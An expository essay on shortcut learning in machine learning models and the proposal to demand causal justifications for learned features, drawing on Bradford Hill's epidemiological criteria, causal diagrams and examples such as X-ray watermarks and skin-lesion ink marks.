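# Requiring a causal justification for the features an AI model relies on, as a defence against shortcut learning

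## Shortcut learning and the proposal to require causal justification

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them, so it labels pasture photographs correctly but misses a cow on a beach. Researchers have found the same pattern in medical imaging, hiring software, game-playing agents and language models.

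One proposed defence borrows from epidemiology, where a researcher who finds that an exposure and a disease occur together must still argue that one causes the other. A developer would have to give a causal justification for each feature a model relies on, explaining why the feature is linked to the target (the thing the model predicts) and why the link will hold where people use the model.

### How a model comes to use features nobody chose

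A feature is any property of the input, or any pattern inside the model, that changes the model's output. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes how developers once wrote code specifying which features of the data mattered, and how automatic extraction has replaced that work. The developer now supplies examples, such as photographs labelled "cow" or "camel", and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors on them. The developer does not tell the algorithm to look for udders or humps. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

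*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The task could be solved in at least three ways, by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used location rather than shape, which people use, and when the researchers moved the objects around, its performance fell to random guessing.

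The network relied on location mostly because it was easy to learn. The usual training algorithms favour simple functions, and the most common measure of error for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. The design of the network also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that models tend to use the shortcut when the intended feature is noisier, since the shortcut then predicts better in the available data. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes the problem, because the larger collection usually has the same regularities.

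### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

Developers normally check a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest, and scoring the model on the part it has not seen. Because the split is random, both parts are samples from the same distribution, and the test set is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This test catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, nearly all the cows in the test photographs do too, so a model that uses grass to identify cows can still score well.

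The point is easy to put formally. Write P for the distribution that produced the data, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The test score estimates the expected penalty

R_P(f) = E_(x,y)~P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

for a model f. In the star-and-moon data, the shape rule and the location rule give the same answer on every picture that P can produce, so their expected penalties are equal. A test set a thousand times larger would estimate that shared number more precisely and still not separate the rules. Only data from some other distribution Q, in which shape and location disagree, can do that.

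D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens well beyond toy data. They retrained working systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting state. The resulting models scored about equally on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour under conditions that matter in practice. A good i.i.d. score supports only a claim about average performance on future data from P.

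Sometimes the test favours the shortcut. Suppose the background matches the label in 98% of photographs, while a model that uses the animal's shape gets 95% right because fences and other cows hide some of the animals. Anyone who chooses by score will choose a model that uses the background. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real case, a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the best-scoring model on that data had to use them, although nobody would expect to find them on an undiagnosed patient.

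### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues gave the term its present sense. They define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Some rules solve the training data, and some of those also solve an i.i.d. test. Of the rules that solve both, only the intended solution keeps working when the data change systematically, and the rest are shortcuts. A shortcut feature is one whose link to the target holds in the training setting but not in the settings where people will use the model.

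Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A shift may make a model fail altogether, or it may make the model misgeneralize, continuing to behave competently while following the wrong feature or goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and still made its way capably to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent could earn it equally well by learning to reach the coin or to go right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

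Language models also learn shortcuts, though less visible ones. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) connects some of their confident factual errors to associations in the training text, and reports that these errors persist in larger models.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "spurious correlation" differently. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12, or 4%, used a causal definition. The most common idea, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalize to new data. This second sense is the relevant one for shortcuts, so here a spurious correlation means a statistical association that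 does not hold across the settings of interest. The same correlation can therefore be spurious for one use and sound for another. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of photographs of water birds and land birds, in which the lake behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to identify the bird, but is what the model should use to identify the habitat.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows which things influence which. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Here is a small one, which extends an example of Bell and Wang's about the moon:

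```
night-time light  <--  moon phase  -->  tidal range  -->  width of exposed beach
```

A model could predict tidal range, the difference between high and low water, quite well from any one of three features: moon phase, the width of beach that the sea uncovers, or night-time light. Moon phase is a cause of tidal range, and the width of uncovered beach is an effect of it. Night-time light is neither, but it is associated with tidal range because moon phase affects both. The largest tides come at full and new moon, on the brightest and darkest nights. Epidemiologists call a common cause like moon phase a confounder.

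A model that predicts the tide from night-time light can fail when a floodlight is installed in the harbour or the sky is cloudy for a week, because both change the light without changing the tide. A model that uses the width of the beach can fail when a bulldozer widens it. None of these changes affects a model that uses the phase of the moon. But night-time light would work well under reliably clear skies, far from any town, because the path from the light back to the moon and on to the tide would be the same in use as in training. A path that stays the same in this way is called a conserved path. In that setting the light is not a shortcut, even though it is non-causal in the statistician's sense.

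Selection bias can also cause two variables to be associated when neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, list it alongside direct causation, reverse causation and confounding. It arises when the feature and the target both affect which examples end up in the data. For example, if a collector keeps only photographs that show a water bird or are signed by a well-known photographer, signatures and water birds will be associated in the collection even if they are not associated in the world.

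### Two causal questions

People who ask for a causal explanation of a model may want to know what caused the model's output or what causes the target in the world, and the two answers can be unrelated.

CHAI, a British research hub on health-care AI, gives an example in *Causality in Explainable AI*. Researchers applied a tool called ReX to a model that detects brain tumours. ReX finds a part of an image that is sufficient to produce the model's classification. On one scan it picked out roughly the tumour. On another, which the model also classified correctly, it picked out the patient's eyeball, which caused the model's output but not the tumour.

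The confusion is harder to spot when the feature sounds sensible. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers of a subscription service, so they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal less likely. Reports and renewal were correlated because of a common cause missing from the model's data, which was how much customers needed the product. Those who needed it more used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often. Dillon and colleagues do not regard this as a defect in a model meant for forecasting revenue, but it becomes one when a manager uses the model to decide how to keep customers.

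*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses "variable" for the thing in the world and "feature" for the corresponding input to the model. Intervening on a feature changes only that input. For example, overwriting the blood pressure in a patient's record may change a prediction of sepsis without changing the patient's condition.

Under the proposal, a reviewer needs to know which features cause the model's output, since those are the ones that need a justification, and what connects each of them to the target, since that connection is the justification. A convincing account of how sepsis lowers blood pressure doesn't justify a model that relies on the patient's ward instead. A feature doesn't have to cause the target to be justified. For example, bug reports can predict renewals because customers who need the product both complain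 and renew. This is a causal account even though complaining doesn't cause renewals.

### The proposal as an argument

Testing models on shifted data is an obvious alternative to requiring causal justification, but someone has to choose the shift. No model can work under every conceivable distribution, and Bell and Wang found that researchers who ask for generalization rarely specify what a model should generalize to. A causal account, if correct, indicates in advance which changes would break the link between a feature and what it predicts.

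*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich, presents a legal version of the demand as a judgment by a fictional court in a city of animals. The police department there hires with a model whose scores correlate with later job performance but which rejects nearly all herbivores. One of its inputs is the applicant's favourite song. The court rules that the department must go beyond correlation and show that the model does more than detect species indirectly, preferably by explaining the "chains of causation" between the inputs and good police work. For example, up-tempo music might motivate officers to exercise, and fitter officers might catch more criminals, which would make motivation the hidden variable connecting song to performance. The burden falls on the department because it has the data and chose the model. Grimmelmann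 and Westreich were concerned with discrimination, and their court imposes the duty only on models that disadvantage a protected group. They do cite a real precedent, however. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, advised that a variable used in credit scoring should have an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness as well as a statistical one.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, adds a philosophical argument, comparing a model that depends on shortcuts to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Someone who reads the clock forms a true belief but could easily have been wrong, and so does not know the time. On this view, even a very accurate model does not deserve trust if it gets its answers from the wrong features.

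Generalized to all features of all models, the proposal rests on four premises:

1. Separation: shortcut features lack a sound causal account, and reliable features have one.
2. Recovery: developers or auditors can find and name the features a model uses.
3. Judgement: reviewers can tell a sound account from an invented one.
4. Benefit: rejecting the features that fail the demand improves the model's behaviour in use, at a tolerable cost.

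The conclusion is that requiring a causal justification catches shortcuts. Separation, Recovery and Judgement are enough to establish this, and Benefit adds that catching shortcuts is worthwhile. Separation combines two claims, that shortcuts lack sound causal accounts and that reliable features have them, and either can be false while the other is true. Any shortcut that does have a sound account will pass review. If some reliable features lack one, reviewers will reject useful predictors, and that loss counts against Benefit.

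### How much to demand

How well the requirement works depends largely on what justification a developer must provide. Under a weak requirement, any plausible story would be enough. A developer could justify using favourite song as a feature by saying that "lively music goes with an active temperament".

A middle version of the requirement would make the department commit to a specific path, from song to motivation to fitness to arrests, and argue that this path will still exist among future applicants. This account is harder to write, because serving officers had no reason to lie about their taste in music, whereas applicants who learn how the scoring works have a strong reason to.

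A strong demand accepts only an account that has passed tests it could have failed. For example, the department might assign playlists to officers at random and measure whether those given faster music exercise more. The demand made by Grimmelmann and Westreich's court is somewhere between the middle and the strong one. The court mentions "empirically validated evidence" for the music story, but elsewhere accepts a plausible causal story with a reasonable basis in evidence. Epidemiologists have argued over the same range of demands since at least 1965, when Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including plausibility and experiment.

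The choice of demand changes which premise the argument depends on most. Under the weak demand, it depends almost entirely on Judgement, because a reviewer has only the causal story to go on. The strong demand relies less on the reviewer's judgement but makes Benefit harder to defend, because somebody has to pay to test every feature, and a large model may have a great many.

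## What epidemiologists ask before calling an association causal

Epidemiologists developed much of how they now argue from association to cause during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Around 1950, Austin Bradford Hill, Richard Doll and their colleagues compared about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer to a similar number with other conditions. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, were more common among the cancer patients.

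The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had introduced randomisation into experiments, was not persuaded that smoking caused lung cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) he pointed out that when A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or a third thing X may cause both. Assigning A at random rules out the last two, because the experimenter then knows that only chance determined A. But nobody could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and make another thousand smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher thought that without such an experiment, even nineteen studies that agreed were "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". A developer with a set of training photographs has the same problem, because nobody decided at random which animals would be photographed on grass.

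### From the smoking dispute to Hill's lecture

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied to the argument about X in 1959. As Zwahlen, of the University of Bern, recounts, they relied partly on the size of the association. Smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at about sixty times. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that X multiplies a person's risk by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have X, the ratio of the two death rates is

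ratio = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

This ratio cannot exceed either r or p₁/p₀. To produce a ratio of nine, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and also raise the risk at least ninefold. In most cases the requirement would be much stricter. If half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had X, X would have to multiply the risk by 161.

In 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, let several bodies, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, strike names from a list of candidates, then chose ten scientists who had taken no public position. In *Criteria for Judgment*, part of its 1964 report, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health named five criteria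 for judging whether an association is causal: consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence. It called causal significance "a matter of judgment" and held that no single criterion was enough. The committee concluded that smoking causes cancer of the lung and, in men, of the larynx.

In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine in January 1965, Hill asked whether a change in A would change how often B happens, and declined to define causation philosophically. He listed nine "viewpoints", the committee's five criteria and four more. Each has a counterpart for a learned feature.

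| Viewpoint | Hill's question about an exposure and a disease | Question about a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | How well does the feature predict the target? |
| Consistency | Have different people found the association in different places and by different methods? | Does the feature still predict at sites that supplied no training data? |
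| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease and not with others? | Does the feature go with this target and not with others? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the disease? | Is the feature a cause or an effect of the target, and will it exist when the model makes its prediction? |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Does more of the feature go with a higher chance of the target? |
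| Plausibility | Does current biology offer a mechanism? | Can someone explain why the feature and the target go together? |
| Coherence | Would a causal reading conflict with known facts about the disease? | Does the feature's role conflict with what experts know about the target? |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when someone removes the exposure? | What happens to the predictions when someone changes the feature? |
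| Analogy | Does a similar exposure cause a similar disease? | Do similar features work in similar models? |

### Strength and gradient

Hill first considered the strength of the association. In the eighteenth century Percival Pott correctly linked scrotal cancer to chimney sweeping because the excess among sweeps was so large. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died of it about 200 times as often as workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oil. Hill argued that if something other than smoking explained the lung cancer figures, it would have to be so closely associated with smoking that it should be easy to detect.

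Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, accept only a narrow version of this argument. A strong association rules out one weak confounder or some other modest bias as the whole explanation, but a strong confounder could still account for it. Down syndrome, for example, is strongly associated with birth order, but only because the mothers of later-born children tend to be older.

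Strong confounders are common in training data. If 98% of the cow photographs show grass and only 2% of the other photographs do, grass is 49 times as common with cows, and the whole difference may come from where photographers find cows. Training also selects features because they predict the label, so a feature under review usually meets the strength criterion already.

A model's weights are no better a guide to what causes the target. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives an example with data generated from a known causal diagram. A linear model fitted to the data accounted for 94% of the variation in the target and gave five features weights between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value, though three of the five did not cause the target.

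Rankings of features can mislead in the same way. Vineis (2025), in *Causality and exposome*, imagines a model of heart disease that ranks obesity first, ultra-processed food second and social position third. Ultra-processed food may harm the heart partly by causing obesity, and social position affects both diet and weight. The ranking therefore doesn't show which factors are the most important causes.

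Hill illustrated a gradient, or dose-response relationship, with lung cancer deaths among doctors. The yearly death rate per 1,000 was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked more. A confounder can produce the same pattern if its own relationship with the disease has a gradient. Rothman and Greenland note that the risk of Down syndrome rises steadily with birth order, because mothers tend to be older at later births and the risk rises with their age. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, conclude that a gradient may add less to a causal case than people commonly assume.

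A shortcut can easily show a gradient too. The more grass there is in a photograph, the more likely it was taken in a pasture. If a reviewer looks for the gradient in the model's output instead of the data, it may only reflect the form of the model, since a linear model's output rises or falls steadily with every feature that has a nonzero weight.

### Consistency and specificity

The 1964 committee had 29 retrospective studies of smoking and lung cancer, which began with patients and asked about their past, and 7 prospective ones, which followed people forward in time. Hill cared more about the difference in methods than the number of studies. He described a study that asks ulcer patients about recent crises at home and compares them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him may postpone a hernia repair, but he must go to hospital at once if he has a perforated ulcer. The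 ulcer patients will therefore report more recent crises, so crises will seem to cause ulcers, and repeating the study exactly will give the same wrong answer.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data is an exact repetition of this kind. D'Agostino McGowan (2016), in *Hill for the data scientist*, translates consistency as reproducing an analysis and replicating its findings. For a learned feature, that isn't enough if the team replicating the work collects its photographs in the same way as the first team. External validation, testing a model on data from a place or population that supplied no training data, is closer to what Hill wanted.

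Passing such a test at several hospitals is good evidence, provided the hospitals differ in the right ways. Rothman and Greenland point out that consistency rules out only explanations involving something that varies between the studies. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks would do well at every hospital where doctors draw them.

An association can be causal even if it is absent in some settings. Transfusions can cause HIV infection, but only when the blood contains the virus, so a study that finds no infections doesn't show that transfusions are always safe. A developer has the narrower question of whether a model can rely on a feature in particular places. If the feature stops predicting the outcome in one of them, the model should not rely on it there, even if the feature causes the outcome.

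Shimonovich and colleagues similarly restate consistency as transportability, the extent to which an effect found in one setting can be used to infer the effect in another. Their example is alcohol, which may make tuberculosis more likely by weakening the immune system. HIV also weakens it, so an estimate of alcohol's effect from a population where HIV is rare may be wrong for one where it is common. A causal diagram shows which differences between the populations matter.

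Specificity, meaning that an exposure is associated with particular diseases and not others, is hard to apply to the features a model uses. Hill's example was a Welsh nickel refinery with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were close to expected. However, Hill warned against insisting on this pattern, because one source can cause several diseases. Milk, for example, can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and others.

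Requiring learned features to be specific to one condition could favour shortcuts. Ink marks are highly specific because they accompany suspected skin cancer and little else, whereas fever accompanies many illnesses but is still useful in diagnosing them.

A modified version of specificity is more useful. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, repeats an example about cycle helmets, which should prevent head injuries but not injuries to other parts of the body. If riders with helmets also have fewer of those other injuries, perhaps careful riders are more likely to wear helmets. Epidemiologists call the other injuries a negative control, because the exposure cannot affect them but the suspected confounder can. A reviewer could similarly cover the lesion in each of the skin photographs and train a model on what remains. If that model still predicts cancer, the rest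 of the image contains information about the diagnosis. Shimonovich and colleagues caution that good negative controls are hard to find, since most things that share a confounder are also causally connected in other ways.

### Temporality

A cause must come before its effect. Rothman and Greenland, who criticise nearly everything else on Hill's list, call this criterion "inarguable". Hill asked whether a diet leads to a disease or the early stages of the disease change what people eat. Fisher had raised the same doubt about smoking, suggesting that a precancerous condition might cause people to smoke.

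Hill's test would reject much of diagnostic medicine if it were applied literally to learned features. The doctors in Hill and Doll's first study could identify lung cancers by the shadows they cast on X-rays. The tumour comes first and causes the shadow, so the shadow fails Hill's test as a cause of cancer, but it is what a model should look for. A feature that is an effect of the target is called anti-causal. Producing the feature would not produce the disease, but the feature can still be a reliable sign of it.

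Time order still helps a developer explain a feature in the right causal direction. Shadows are good evidence of tumours, but an account of how shadows cause tumours would be wrong. Developers can also use time order to check whether a feature will exist when the model makes its prediction. A tumour casts its shadow before anyone reads the X-ray, whereas the ink marks appear only once a doctor suspects cancer.

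### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

The proposal to require a causal justification rests most directly on plausibility, which Hill was most doubtful about demanding. He thought a biological mechanism would be helpful but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. A nineteenth-century essayist listed the idea that a traveller might catch typhus from the vermin on the bodies of the sick as an absurd association, but lice do carry typhus. Similarly, no one in Pott's time knew of a biological reason for chimney sweeps to get cancer.

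The causes in these cases were real, although they sounded absurd. A reviewer of models also has to worry about plausible explanations that are wrong, as doctors have learned from treatments that had convincing mechanisms but did not work. Höfler, citing the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, notes that people can often explain an association easily once they have seen it, so a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing. Under the proposal, the explanation will nearly always come afterwards, because training finds the feature before anyone tries to justify it.

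Unlike plausibility, coherence requires only that a causal interpretation not seriously conflict with what is already known. In Hill's example, lung cancer had become more common as smoking had, and the difference in rates between men and women was consistent with their smoking habits. Hill didn't count missing evidence as a conflict. For example, arsenic causes skin cancer in people, although nobody had then produced the effect in another animal. Shimonovich and colleagues find coherence hard to separate from plausibility and see little use for it, but it can prompt a reviewer to look further. If a model predicts more renewals from customers who report more bugs, this conflicts with managers' knowledge that bugs don't encourage renewal, which is a reason to look for a common cause.

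Hill illustrated analogy with thalidomide and rubella. Because both harm unborn children, he said, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. Rothman and Greenland reply that inventive scientists can find analogies everywhere. The nearest analogies for a learned feature are usually features of other models trained on similar data, and those models may have learned the same shortcut. Analogy works better as a reason for suspicion. Someone who knows about the ink marks has good reason to look for rulers, labels and other things doctors add to photographs.

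### Experiment

Hill expected experiments to provide the strongest support for a causal claim. He was thinking mainly of preventive action, such as reducing the dust in a workshop and seeing whether people then fell ill less often. With a model, a researcher can change the feature directly, for example by adding ink to photographs of harmless moles. If the predicted chance of cancer rises, the model is using the ink, and the rise is a mistake because the moles haven't changed.

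Editing a photograph shows only what causes the model's output, whereas Hill's experiments changed something in the world itself. Finding out whether ink marks will keep predicting cancer requires changing how the photographs are taken, perhaps by taking them before a doctor has seen the patient.

Experiments can also mislead. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria and drains the swamps in some districts but not in others. Malaria falls in the drained districts, as the theory predicts, but it falls because mosquitoes bred in the swamps. Similarly, adding ink to a photograph also makes it darker, so the researcher needs to check that the model isn't responding to the darkness rather than the ink.

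### Using the list as a guide or as a set of rules

Hill meant his viewpoints to help people decide whether any other explanation was as likely as causation, or more so. He did not believe that anyone could lay down "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for cause and effect, and he said that none of the viewpoints was indispensable, though Höfler objects that temporality is. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that textbooks and teachers turned the viewpoints into a checklist, with no method for deciding when each item is met or how to combine the results. They knew of no study of whether conclusions reached with causal criteria were more likely to hold up later.

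*Two Surgeon General's reports* gives some idea of how such a list works in practice. Parascandola and colleagues compared the 1964 report with one from 1982 that used the same five criteria, looking at four cancers. In 1964 the committee mentioned temporality and specificity only for lung cancer. Strength and coherence seemed to matter most. Neither report called smoking a cause of any cancer for which the pooled odds ratio was below 3, by Parascandola and colleagues' own calculation. (The odds ratio here is the odds of having smoked among patients, divided by the odds among people without the disease.)

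Bladder cancer fell below that level both times, at 2.28 and then 2.02. By 1982, 16 of 18 studies of it were positive, a higher share than the 14 of 17 that the committee had found convincing for cancer of the larynx in 1964. Researchers have since clearly linked bladder cancer to smoking. A panel that judged learned features this way would rely heavily on the strength of an association, which is usually high for shortcuts.

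*Attributes for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Observational Databases* (2014) tested some of the viewpoints and got a different ranking. It turned them into numbers computed from patient records, to see which would help an algorithm identify the side effects of drugs. The measures of specificity added information. The measures of dosage and experiment were only weakly related to the right answers, probably because of limitations in the data and methods, such as the difficulty of comparing prescriptions measured in different units.

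Defenders of the list say it was only meant to guide judgement. Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, quote a close colleague of Hill's who called it an "aid to thought". *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* adds that statistical methods also require subjective judgement, because somebody has to choose their assumptions. The list is still used as a guide, and the European Food Safety Authority cites it alongside more elaborate frameworks in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

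This is a good defence of Hill, but it helps a regulator less, because a regulator has to tell developers what will pass. Judgement also requires some understanding of the system being judged. Höfler argues that most of the viewpoints depend on a theory of how the surrounding causes fit together, and that deciding whether to apply one of them approaches a coin toss as the system becomes more complex. An image model with thousands of overlapping features, few of which anyone has named, is complex in this sense.

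Rothman and Greenland describe a middle course, in which researchers use the viewpoints to derive tests between rival explanations. In the 1970s, women who took oestrogen had higher rates of endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. Either oestrogen caused the cancer, or it caused bleeding that sent women to doctors, who then found cancers that were already there. The first explanation predicted that risk would increase with longer use, and the second that it would be highest among women who had recently started, since the bleeding tends to begin early. Recent users had the same excess whether they had taken oestrogen for a long or a short time, so extra detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. The gradient was useful here because the two explanations predicted different ones. A developer could do the same by naming the most likely shortcut explanation for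 a feature and finding data on which it and the causal explanation predict different results.

Hill also thought that the amount of evidence needed should depend on what people would do with the conclusion. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking. Phillips and Goodman regard this as perhaps his most important lesson, and it also applies to the features a model uses. Removing a hospital's logo from its X-rays does almost no harm, so a mild suspicion that it is a shortcut is enough. A reviewer should want much better evidence before removing the best predictor from a model that warns of sepsis, because doing so could lead to deaths.

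Experiment and consistency across sites that differ in relevant ways are the most useful tests of a learned feature, because a shortcut can fail both. Temporality helps when the question is whether the feature will be available in use, and specificity helps in the form of negative controls. Strength and gradient rarely separate a shortcut from a reliable feature, though they sound convincing. A developer can supply plausibility and analogy without collecting any new data. Requiring only a plausible story therefore means relying on the support that a developer can most easily invent, and that Hill thought nobody could demand.

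## How a shortcut differs causally from a reliable feature

Hill asked whether an exposure causes a disease, but a model can predict well from features that do not cause the target, just as a radiologist can find a tumour by its shadow. Whether the Separation premise is true therefore depends on what a "sound causal account" of a feature has to establish. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines shortcuts by whether the causal paths between feature and target change when a model moves from training into use, so a reliable feature need not be a cause.

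### Open and conserved paths

A path in a causal diagram is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it makes the variables at its ends statistically associated, as the path from night-time light through the moon to the tide does.

A path is closed if two of its arrows point at the same variable. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of skin damage, which both sunlight and certain genes can cause. People who get more sun are no more or less likely to have those genes. But if a researcher studies only people with damaged skin, the path opens, because those who got little sun are more likely to have the genes.

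Bellamy and colleagues apply this to a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers train it on images from four hospitals and want to use it at others. Some of the four treat more COVID-19 patients than the rest, and each prints its own watermark in the corner of the image. For a fifth hospital that prints none, the diagram changes:

```
training:     lung opacity  <--  COVID-19  -->  admitting hospital  -->  watermark
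fifth site:   lung opacity  <--  COVID-19                                (none)
```

Lung opacity, the cloudy area that infection produces on an X-ray, is a non-shortcut feature because all of its open paths to the target, COVID-19, are conserved. The watermark is a shortcut feature because at least one of its open paths to the target is not conserved. The number of ribs is an irrelevant feature because it has no open path to the target in the training data.

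Given enough data, training discards irrelevant features on its own. But it keeps both opacity and the watermark, because both predict COVID-19 at the four hospitals. Bellamy and colleagues argue that only causal knowledge can distinguish them. Comparing the four hospitals might show that a feature's link to COVID-19 varies among them, but not whether that link will hold at a fifth.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a more general reason why data are not enough, which is that opposing causal models can be constructed to fit any training set equally well. COVID-19 might send people to a particular hospital, or living in a badly affected district might make people both more likely to be infected and more likely to use that hospital. The X-rays alone cannot show which account is right. The difference hardly matters here, because under either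 account the watermark predicts the disease only through one hospital's printing habits. A reviewer can be wrong about some of the causal arrows and still judge the feature correctly, as long as the mistake does not hide where the causal path breaks.

### How the path can break

Bellamy and colleagues describe three causal structures that produce shortcuts. In the X-ray example, the shortcut is an effect of the target, because COVID-19 influences which hospital a patient goes to and the hospital determines the watermark.

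A shortcut can also share a common cause with the target. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead, partly from whether a doctor has prescribed donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In clinics that prescribe it only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is close, because advanced symptoms lead to both. A model trained in those clinics will overestimate the risk in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of the disease.

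Finally, the feature can cause the target in training but not in deployment. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a well-known model of pneumonia deaths, which learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma improved their chances because the hospital often sent them straight to intensive care. But the project was meant to help decide which patients to admit, and patients awaiting that decision have not yet had that treatment. Used this way, the model would make the dangerous mistake of rating asthmatic patients as low risk.

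Besides these three structures, Bellamy and colleagues mention paths that open through selection, as when a collector's choice of photographs ties signatures to water birds. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared selection, effects of the target and common causes by building each into three collections of text. To imitate an effect of the target, for instance, they inserted words that usually agreed with the label. They then reversed the association in the test data. Ordinary training evidently picked up the shortcut however it had arisen, since in all nine combinations an ordinarily trained classifier did 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points worse than one trained to ignore associations that varied between its training sets.

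### Why a true causal story is not enough

A shortcut can be causally connected to the label. In the X-ray example, a chain of causal arrows runs from COVID-19 to the watermark. A developer could truthfully write that infected people went to a hospital with a COVID-19 ward and that this hospital stamps its X-rays, but the model would still fail at the fifth hospital. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, summarise Bellamy and colleagues as defining a shortcut by its "non-causal" correlation with the label. This is an easy misreading, and it would make the proposed requirement look much simpler than it is.

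Lung opacity has the opposite problem, since a reviewer who accepted only causes of the target would reject it. Asking whether a feature is causal can therefore give the wrong answer about both features. It is more useful to ask whether, and where, the path from feature to target stays the same.

This affects how much to demand of a developer. The weak version of the requirement, which accepts any plausible story, would allow a model to rely on the watermark. The middle version would not, because nobody could honestly argue that the path will still exist at a hospital that prints no watermark. Separation is false if a sound account only has to be true of the training data. If the account must also establish that the path is conserved, Separation is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding out whether the path is in fact conserved.

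Subbaswamy and colleagues give a formal version of the test. In a causal diagram, they mark every arrow that might change between settings as unstable. The probability of the target given a set of features is stable if no open path from those features to the target contains an unstable arrow and the mechanism that produces the target is itself stable. A reviewer can check the diagram one arrow at a time, which is easier than judging a whole causal explanation at once.

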